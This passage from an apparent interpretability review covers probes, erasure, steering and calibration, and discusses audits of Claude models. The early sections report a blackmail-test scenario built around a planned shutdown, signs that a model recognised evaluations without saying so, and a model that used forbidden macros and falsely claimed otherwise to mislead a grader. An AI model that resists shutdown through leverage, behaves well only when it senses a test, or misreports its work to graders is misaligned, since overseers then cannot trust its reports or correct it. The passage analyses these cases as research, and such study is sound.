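The objection matters less if the decoder is a copy of the target and the aim is to discover what the target knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the Llama model above, had learned to exploit fictional flaws. Automated auditors using the NLA could discover that the model knew about the flaws, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbalizer may have drawn on its own memory of the invented study, but that memory came from the target.

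Whether the information comes from the target's activations or the verbalizer's own reasoning matters more when we want to know what the target was representing at a particular moment. Anthropic faced such a question when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. Yet one of the NLA's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

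To study this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description contained such a sign. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never said in any transcript that it might be in a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

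Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the readings changed when they ought to:

| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared evaluations with real use | higher on evaluations | higher on many of them |
| Steered the model towards or away from recognizing a test | up or down | as expected on all six evaluations |
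| Rewrote prompts to look more realistic | down | equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

To steer the model, they used the difference between activations on a prompt containing the statement that it was being tested and activations on a similar prompt without that statement. They had Claude do the rewriting, for example by turning formal exam questions into messages from someone who had just run a chemistry experiment.

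Together, the results make it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random, but they are weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 had concluded it was being tested. Two of the three comparisons change the text, so the verbalizer could produce the same results by detecting exam-like wording in the activations and inferring a test from it. The third, steering, can use the same prompts throughout, but the verbalizer may then be describing only the direction that the researchers added. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, which is a weaker claim than that the model believed it was being tested.

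Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions than a model that rereads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer sees only one activation at a time.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, partly because one description out of 50 is enough to make a transcript count as aware. If the check wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, independently of the others, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

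1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The researchers therefore use the percentages to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response of several thousand, which makes a short remark easy to miss. But the descriptions did not mention the model's suspicion even next to the words in which the model raised it. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the model had no suspicion. The readings also do not establish whether suspicion influenced the decision not to blackmail Kyle, which would require an intervention.

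Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, includes a different kind of NLA reading. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it had not. According to the NLA's descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model's output contained no such reasoning. Anyone reading the script could see that the claim was false, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no independent test of it for that transcript.

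## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe finds

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe or decoder finds, researchers change that information inside the model and observe the output. The main methods are erasure, steering and swapping. Erasure removes the information from the activations, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and swapping exchanges one piece of information for another. Both test whether changing the information is enough to change the behaviour.

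### Erasing a direction

Suppose a linear probe reads a property along a direction w, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. To erase the property, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Take an activation of three numbers, h = (3, 4, 5), and a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The product w · h is 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5, so

h′ = (3, 4, 5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 5)

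The probe's reading, w · h′, is now 0. Suppose the property is whether a statement is true, and the reading was 5 for true statements and −5 for false ones before the erasure. Suppose also that the model's logit margin of YES over NO equals the third number. The erasure leaves this margin at 5, so the model still answers YES.

An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the erased information, because the third number could stand for different things. It might record how formal the text is, in which case the model's answer doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Or it might be a second copy of the verdict, 5 for true statements and −5 for false ones. The answer would then depend entirely on whether the statement is true, but the erasure would still leave it unchanged.

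Training a new probe on the erased activations would distinguish these two models, because the new probe would find the second copy. But a real network may also hold copies at other text positions, or recompute the information in a later layer, and a new probe in the same place would miss both.

A changed output can be misleading as well. If w also carries other information the model needs, such as the sentence's grammar, erasing w could change the answer for reasons unrelated to truth.

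Steering adds instead of subtracting, h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. In the example, this changes only the first two numbers. The margin stays at 5 in both models however large α is, so failed steering is as ambiguous as failed erasure.

### Amnesic probing

According to Barez and colleagues, probing was an active area of research between 2016 and 2019, and these studies found many kinds of information in models' activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how much of this information a model uses. They erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the final activations of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

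A single projection would have left copies of the information about the property behind, so the researchers used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a classifier for the property, removed the directions it used, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any erasure, BERT's accuracy was about 94%, a high figure because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

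| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after erasure | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
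| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe for the start of a phrase was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but erasing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for predicting words was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase-start result alone shows that information can be easy to decode even when removing it has no measurable effect on the output.

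This finding applies only to the final activations. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depended slightly on the task. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point.

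The first row of the table shows a problem with INLP. It removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly all the information in them, whichever directions are removed. Accuracy fell to 7.1% with the chosen directions and 12.3% with random ones, so very little of the damage is specific to grammatical relations.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction. This removes only one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical relations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also uses the labels to find what to remove. It provably removes all linear information about the property, and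 it changes the activations as little as possible.

These are BERT's accuracies after each kind of erasure, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets:

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

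With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal on two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether BERT uses those two. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, so BERT does seem to use all three. However, erasing grammatical relations caused a drop of 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study. The properties' order of importance also changed, with the detailed part of speech now appearing to matter more than the grammatical relation.

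Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest the other three properties, partly because the original data were unavailable. The phrase-boundary result, the best evidence that decodable information can go unused, therefore still depends on the 2020 experiment. INLP's side effects are less worrying for this result because INLP removed few directions and did no damage.

### Which parts of a truth direction affect the answer

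Results about grammar in BERT may not apply to truth in a chatbot. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a September preprint, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while prompting the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. The probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers wanted to know which parts of the probe's direction affect the model's answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, in which each feature has a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ. The probe's reading is then approximately a sum over the features:

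w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + ...

Researchers ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ aligns with the probe's direction w. The second used how much a small change in the feature's strength would alter the logit margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6, but 88 of the 100 features best aligned with the probe were still not among the 100 to which the margin is most sensitive.

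The researchers subtracted groups of features from the activations at layer 20. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

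Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction as a whole affects the output, and the results are less discouraging for probes than the title suggests. Choosing features by alignment alone failed to find the important ones because it ignores how active they are. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.6 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.06 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 5 adds 1. When the researchers took strength into account, the 16 features they selected changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features.

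When Gemma was instructed to answer incorrectly, removing the shared features did not make it honest. It had only partly followed the instruction, and 40% of its answers were correct before the removal. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell to 33%. These figures imply that at least 70 of the 86 "True" answers had been correct. We would expect this if the features carry evidence that a statement is true, since removing that evidence would push the answer towards "False".

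Tiwari and colleagues tested one layer of one model with one sparse autoencoder, and nobody knows whether a 12% overlap is typical. They also note that the features influencing the answer in this setting may not be part of a general mechanism for deception.

### Steering that fails to correct errors

If a probe can detect that a model is making an error, steering along the probe's direction might correct the error. Earlier results were mixed. Steering towards "unsolvable" worked in only some models in the solvability study by Xiros and colleagues, and steering had no effect in Jayabahu's ally–rival game.

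Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct one type of error in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical exam questions. The model answered each question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", because the model could usually answer the question but had reasoned its way to a wrong answer in those attempts.

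A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing "other" would have been right 66.7% of the time.

Liu then tried 29 settings of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, the layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors chosen for the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the general direction from incorrect to correct answers lowered it by 12.1 points.

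Weak steering does not explain this. When Liu reran three of the conditions and recorded the full responses, between 38% and 56% of the answers had changed, but they had not improved. The same code could steer the model towards refusing requests, so the software was working.

Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model's performance seems to depend on something in this direction, even though pushing along it doesn't correct errors. Liu's explanation is that the direction is entangled with others that the model needs for the task. About 88% of it lies along the general direction between correct and incorrect answers. But Liu acknowledges that the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. Erasing it would lower accuracy in that case too.

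The evidence from erasure is also weaker than the abstract suggests. According to a footnote, Liu removed a single difference between averages and never tested full LEACE, although the abstract calls the method LEACE. A variant that adjusted for the spread of activations within each group lowered the score by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

Timing may be part of the problem. The probe read the last token of the finished response. A probe that read the last token of the prompt was only 54.4% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is reasoning, and the model may already have produced the wrong answer by the time a probe can read the signal clearly.

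A small nonlinear network, trained on the same examples to adjust the activations, did better than any fixed direction. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. The gain is modest and needs replication, but it suggests that some of the failure comes from adding the same vector every time.

#### Three ways to find a correctness direction

A probe's weights may be the wrong direction for steering because they are trained to separate examples, not to change the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, October 2026) compared three ways of finding a direction for correct reasoning. The first used a probe's weights, and the second subtracted the average activation of incorrect cases from that of correct ones. The third skipped classification and directly trained a vector that made a correct final answer more likely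 when added to the activations.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters on number puzzles, choosing a small model so that they could test many layers, components and text positions. The model must combine six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the target is 425, and the model multiplies 6 by 75 and gets stuck. It can then write "BACK", multiply 10 by 50 to get 500, and subtract 75. Because the puzzles are small, a program can determine after every step whether the target can still be reached.

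Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. But none of the three methods found a steering direction that consistently improved the answers. On 256 test puzzles, one of the best settings for the trained vector corrected five answers and made three correct answers wrong. One setting that steered with the probe's weights corrected three and made seven wrong. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

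With so few changed answers, the experiment can't rule out a small benefit, and results from a model this size may not hold for larger ones. Still, the failure makes sense. A correctness direction may only reflect whether the model is on track, so changing it wouldn't give the model the right next step. A model can represent that 450 is a dead end without representing that the next step should be 10 × 50. The trained vector wasn't limited to representing correctness, but a single fixed vector can hardly contain the right next step for every puzzle.

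#### Steering at a site known to matter

Steering might also fail because researchers apply it in the wrong place. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, began by establishing where an intervention could work. The 25.7-million-parameter model had learned to predict from observational evidence how changing one variable affects another. In the difficult cases, correlation and causation point in opposite directions, as when a helpful drug appears harmful because doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients. The model tended to follow the correlation in these cases, even though a linear probe could recover the causal structure from its activations.

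Xun located the problem by transplanting activations. At the positions of the observational evidence in some middle layers, Xun replaced the model's activations with those from a matching case in which the causal structure did affect the answer. This reproduced 89% of the change in behaviour that came from removing the misleading evidence. However, nobody would have the transplanted activations in a real application.

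The next test was whether adding a direction at the same site could do the job. Xun summarized the model's predictions with a straight line:

predicted effect ≈ a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0, where b measures how much the correlation raises all the predictions. Before collecting the data, Xun set a target of b ≤ 0.08.

| Strength of steering | a | b | Prediction when the true effect is −0.2 |
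|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Full | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Steering lowered b but left it far above the target. The predictions in the last column, calculated from the fitted lines, still have the wrong sign at full strength. Calculating a separate direction for each case worked hardly better than using the same direction for all of them.

Xun says the effect levels off, but b was still falling at the highest strength tested, so more steering might have lowered it further. However, a also fell, so the predictions became less sensitive to the true effect, and stronger steering would probably have made this worse.

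The transplant carried more information than the steering vector. It replaced the activation at every position with its exact counterpart, while the steering vector came from an average over positions. Averaging may have discarded the details that made the transplant work. If so, an intervention has to supply the right content as well as target the right site.

Xun also built a version that steered only when a detector judged it necessary. The detector never triggered in the 2,400 responses to the difficult cases, but it triggered in about 7% of the responses that needed no intervention. Someone who checked only the final answers to the difficult cases would have concluded that steering had no effect, when no steering had occurred.

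### Interventions that changed the answer

In July, researchers at Anthropic published a positive result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They describe a small set of representations that a model can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of processing that it can't report. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the reportable representations to the thoughts that people can describe and control.

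The researchers find these representations with a "Jacobian lens", an improved version of the logit lens that first estimates what the remaining layers would do to an activation. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h alters the final activations at that position and later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J, and the lens scores every token in the vocabulary with

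softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The lens also gives each token its own direction in the middle layers. Because J is an average over many contexts, the direction for "Italy" reflects a general tendency to say "Italy" at some point, not just what the model will say next in one prompt.

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how strongly an activation points along each concept's token direction, exchange the two values, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If an activation has 4 along "France" and 1 along "Italy", the swap gives it 1 along "France" and 4 along "Italy". Swapping decoded concepts this way changed the model's answers.

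A swap is more specific than ordinary steering because it replaces one concept with another of the same strength. But the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says, whereas a probe finds them by their correlation with labels, so it would not be surprising if a swap made the model say "Italy" instead of "France". It would be more informative if the swap changed an answer that depends on the concept without naming it, such as "Paris" to "Rome", because later layers must then have used the swapped concept to work out the answer. The researchers report that these representations take part in internal reasoning and that the model can use the same concept for different tasks.

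The erasure experiments support this. The model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences with the whole set of representations suppressed, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

Erasure also provides the kind of evidence that was missing for Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the evaluation. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not otherwise appeared. This suggests that recognizing a test can be part of why a model behaves well in it. The evidence is stronger if removing unrelated concepts does not change the behaviour.

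In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After this training, the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" in these situations, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

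In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. A model could well use information that the lens doesn't show.

#### Copying a probe's verdict into the model's choice

Park and colleagues also report that an intervention improves answers. They train two probes on each layer for multiple-choice questions. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the activation that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. If each probe had only one score, the change would be

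h′ = h + (k − p)w

where k is the knowledge probe's score, p is the prediction probe's score and w is the prediction probe's direction, scaled to length 1. With k = 2 and p = −1, KAPPA adds 3 units along w, which raises the prediction score from −1 to 2. The real version does this for all the options at once.

Park and colleagues report that KAPPA narrowed the gap between the probes and the answers and improved accuracy more than earlier methods of this kind. The directions also partly transferred to tasks that require similar skills and to questions without answer options.

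This is good evidence that the prediction directions affect the model's choice, but it doesn't show that the model uses the knowledge directions. The knowledge probe was trained on labelled answers, and KAPPA writes the probe's output into the part of the activation that determines the choice. So accuracy could improve even if no later layer used the knowledge directions, as with the probe-triggered steering in the solvability study. A more direct test would change the activation only along the knowledge directions and check whether the answer changed to match.

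The two sets of directions are far enough apart for such a test. Park and colleagues found angles of 60 to 80 degrees between them in the middle layers and nearly 90 degrees in later layers, about the same as between random directions. Where the angle is nearly 90 degrees, changing the activations along the knowledge directions would hardly affect the other set at the same layer, so any effect on the answer would have to come from subsequent layers using the knowledge directions.

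### What a sound test needs

An erasure test must first remove the information completely. At a minimum, a new probe should fail on the erased activations. After mean projection, the accuracy of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' probe for grammatical relations fell from 77% to 14%, close to the 11% from always guessing the most common label. Passing this check rules out linear copies in the same place, but not copies that only a nonlinear classifier could read, or copies at other positions. Researchers should therefore also check whether the information returns in later layers before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

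The removal should also do little other damage. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels back after the erasure and retraining its last step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. In the rerun, accuracy recovered to 87% after INLP had erased grammatical relations, and to 97% after mean projection or LEACE. The test is somewhat generous, because Elazar and colleagues gained three to four points from adding the labels and retraining even without erasing anything.

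Random controls test whether any change of the same kind would have the same effect, but they need to match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so removing 16 random ones changes almost nothing. The 1% in Tiwari and colleagues' study is therefore a weak baseline. The comparison with the best-aligned features is more convincing, because removing the shared features changed more answers even though it took away only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the best-aligned features. Liu's ten random directions may also be a weak control, since a random direction among 4,096 dimensions usually captures very little of an activation.

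Finally, the model's output has to stay coherent. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) steered Gemma 3 4B along a direction that encodes whether a gain or loss is settled or exists only on paper, a difference that affects how much risk people take. The model had to reply with a wager and a risk rating, both whole numbers. At one steering strength, 222 of 648 responses broke this format, and extracting numbers from them automatically could have made the errors look like a change in risk-taking. If the direction controlled the wager, steering forward and backward along it should have had opposite effects. Instead, both raised the average wager slightly, by 12 and 7 Swiss francs, and the median change was zero.

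Checking that the model still answers in the correct format is necessary but not sufficient. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, all of Gemma's answers were still "True" or "False" after the features were removed, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass that check. In Liu's study, steering pushed the answers towards a single option, which made up 33% to 52% of them. Researchers can detect this kind of bias by reporting how often the model chooses each option, along with how many wrong answers the intervention corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong.

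## Judging whether a model's estimates of its own correctness are sound

If people have an estimate of how likely each of a model's answers is to be right, they can accept the answers with high estimates and check the rest. The estimate can come from the model's words, its output probabilities or its activations.

The simplest way to get an estimate of a model's correctness is to ask the model how sure it is. Its reply, such as "95%", is its stated confidence. Another estimate is P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" or "yes" when asked whether an answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer from the question alone. A correctness probe's score can also serve as an estimate. Orgad and colleagues, for example, trained such probes to spot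 wrong answers.

These estimates can differ widely for the same answer. If a model claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it might state a confidence of 95% while P(True) is 0.6 and a probe gives 0.2. Researchers test which kind of estimate is most reliable by collecting many answers and comparing each kind with how often the answers are right.

### Two measures of calibration

AUROC is not enough for this comparison because it depends only on the order of the scores. The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by their estimates, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

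ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share right − average estimate|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each estimate p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to five right answers and 0.6 to five wrong ones. Every right answer scores above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1.0. Accuracy is 1 in the 0.9 bin and 0 in the 0.6 bin, so the gaps between score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.6. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.35. The Brier score is (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.185.

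Someone who accepted every answer with an estimate above 0.5 would accept all ten, including the five wrong ones. The ranking is good but the scale is wrong, as with the threshold offset in a model's logit margin. A few labelled examples would be enough to correct the scale.

A predictor that gives 0.5 to all ten answers has the opposite problem:

| Estimates | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
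| 0.9 for right answers, 0.6 for wrong ones | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant predictor has a perfect ECE because half of the answers are right, but it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes this failure as well as bad calibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore treats ECE as a secondary measure and warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the example, a single bin from 0.5 to 1 would lower the probe's ECE from 0.35 to 0.25, since the average estimate is 0.75 and half of the answers are right.

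Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a probe gives 0.7 to equal numbers of history and chemistry answers, and 90% of the history answers but only 50% of the chemistry answers are right, the ECE is 0. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) found groups of inputs on which language models were much worse calibrated than the overall measures suggested.

### When the estimates conflict

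Two confidence estimates can rank answers in the same order but differ in level. For example, a model might state 98%, 95% and 92% confidence in three answers whose P(True) is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined order and calibration separately for 30 models on 10 tasks. It compared stated confidence with token probabilities or, for longer answers, with how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. Stated and internal confidence tended to rise and fall together more closely on easier tasks and in stronger base models. Models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence but were not reliably better calibrated.

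In small models, stated confidence may carry almost no information about whether their answers are correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the directions for calibrated confidence and stated confidence are at right angles in the residual stream.

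Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than P(True). In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had language models judge answers that Llama-3.1-8B had given on MMLU. P(True) and stated confidence ranked the answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.807 and 0.805, but stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.160 compared with 0.219. After a model had trained on about 10,000 marked answers, its ECE fell to 0.017.

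Claims that a probe reveals confidence the model fails to state need to account for how the probe was trained. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a model that forecasts events gave well-calibrated estimates, while the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. It concludes that the problem is more with self-report than with self-knowledge. But a probe trained on known outcomes should be calibrated on similar questions, because its training penalizes miscalibrated scores. A fairer comparison would first adjust the stated probabilities using the same outcomes. The paper's experiments were run, with human feedback, by an automated research platform built by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks.

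#### Right answers that the model rejects

A probe's score and P(True) usually agree, because models tend to judge their right answers correct and their wrong ones incorrect. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a probe has learned to detect correctness or the model's opinion. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested probes on answers that the model misjudges.

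Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematical problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. For every question that produced both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if, for each answer, the model gave either "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 70%. In one illustration, a model wrongly answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives "Yes" a probability of 86%.

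The informative cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. A direction that tracks correctness should give the rejected right answers higher scores. Lu built a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right answers, then applied it to the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction tended to score the accepted wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. Lu had not used the model's judgements to build the direction, and the activations came from before the model was asked to judge the answer.

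Lu then separated the two influences. Lu derived one direction by comparing accepted with rejected answers, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. It predicted the model's judgement on the other subject in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. Lu derived the other direction by comparing right with wrong answers, giving accepted and rejected answers equal weight. It scored below 0.5 for correctness in all eight tests. The correctness and judgement labels are always opposite in these cases, as they are on the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, so a score below 0.5 means the direction was still ranking answers by the model's judgement.

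The study doesn't show how common such conflicts are, because Lu selected questions with mixed results and confident judgements. It also tested only differences between averages, and a probe trained on many conflict cases might do better. But the study shows that a probe can partly measure the same thing as P(True). When it does, agreement between the two adds little evidence that an answer is right.

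### Why calibration can fail on new questions

A probe calibrated on one dataset can be miscalibrated on another if the share of right answers differs. Suppose a certain activation pattern is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. On an easy dataset where 80% of answers are right, the pattern raises the odds that an answer is right from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92%. On a hard dataset where 20% are right, it raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. A probe calibrated on the easy dataset would still give 0.92 for answers with this pattern on the hard one. Its AUROC could be the same on both datasets, since the pattern separates right answers from wrong ones equally well.

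The pattern may also mean something different on the new dataset, in which case correcting for the number of right answers is not enough.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers before its final one. They split the reasoning where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had another language model grade each intermediate answer. Their probe was a small network, often a linear one, that read the last layer's activations at the end of each attempt.

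Zhang and colleagues describe the probes' AUROCs as above 0.7 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but their results include a 0.67, for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. They also describe the calibration errors as below 0.1, but the 24 errors they report range from 0.01 to 0.14, and three are above 0.10. Two of those three are for questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and that test set had at most 30 problems.

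Calibration was much worse on some new datasets. These results are for the same 8-billion-parameter model. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH contains harder problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| MATH | AIME | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | AIME | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | KnowLogic | 0.56 | 0.10 |

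The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked the AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME did, but its calibration error was three times as large. AUROC alone would not have revealed this difference. The probe in the last row had a modest calibration error but was barely better than guessing.

A change in the share of right answers could explain the second row, since about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right on MATH and 35% on AIME. It is unlikely to explain the third, because the share on KnowLogic was 44%. If only the share had changed, the calibration error could not have been larger than that change, about 0.09. This comparison is rough because the training also gave right and wrong answers different weights, but the relation between score and correctness probably changed too.

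*Pause and Reflect* (2026) supports the view that there are two causes, the difficulty of the questions and the behaviour of the scores. It tuned a rule for when a model should answer or abstain. When the rule came from an easier dataset, the error rate on a harder one was several times the target for two of the models. Neither cause was always the main one. Adjusting the rule on 25 labelled questions from the new dataset restored the target error rate in every case, though the model then answered fewer questions.

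*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an even larger failure, in a probe that predicts whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question about it. The probe's ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen on the new data. These accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the old threshold put nearly every case in one category and the new one put nearly every case in the other. The 87% may therefore be little better than always giving the more common answer.

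Even among methods that train a model to state its confidence more accurately, better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. In tests on new datasets, *CALIBER* (2026) found that some of these methods were slightly better than its own at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong, but had larger calibration errors.

### Three reasons to doubt that models know when they are right

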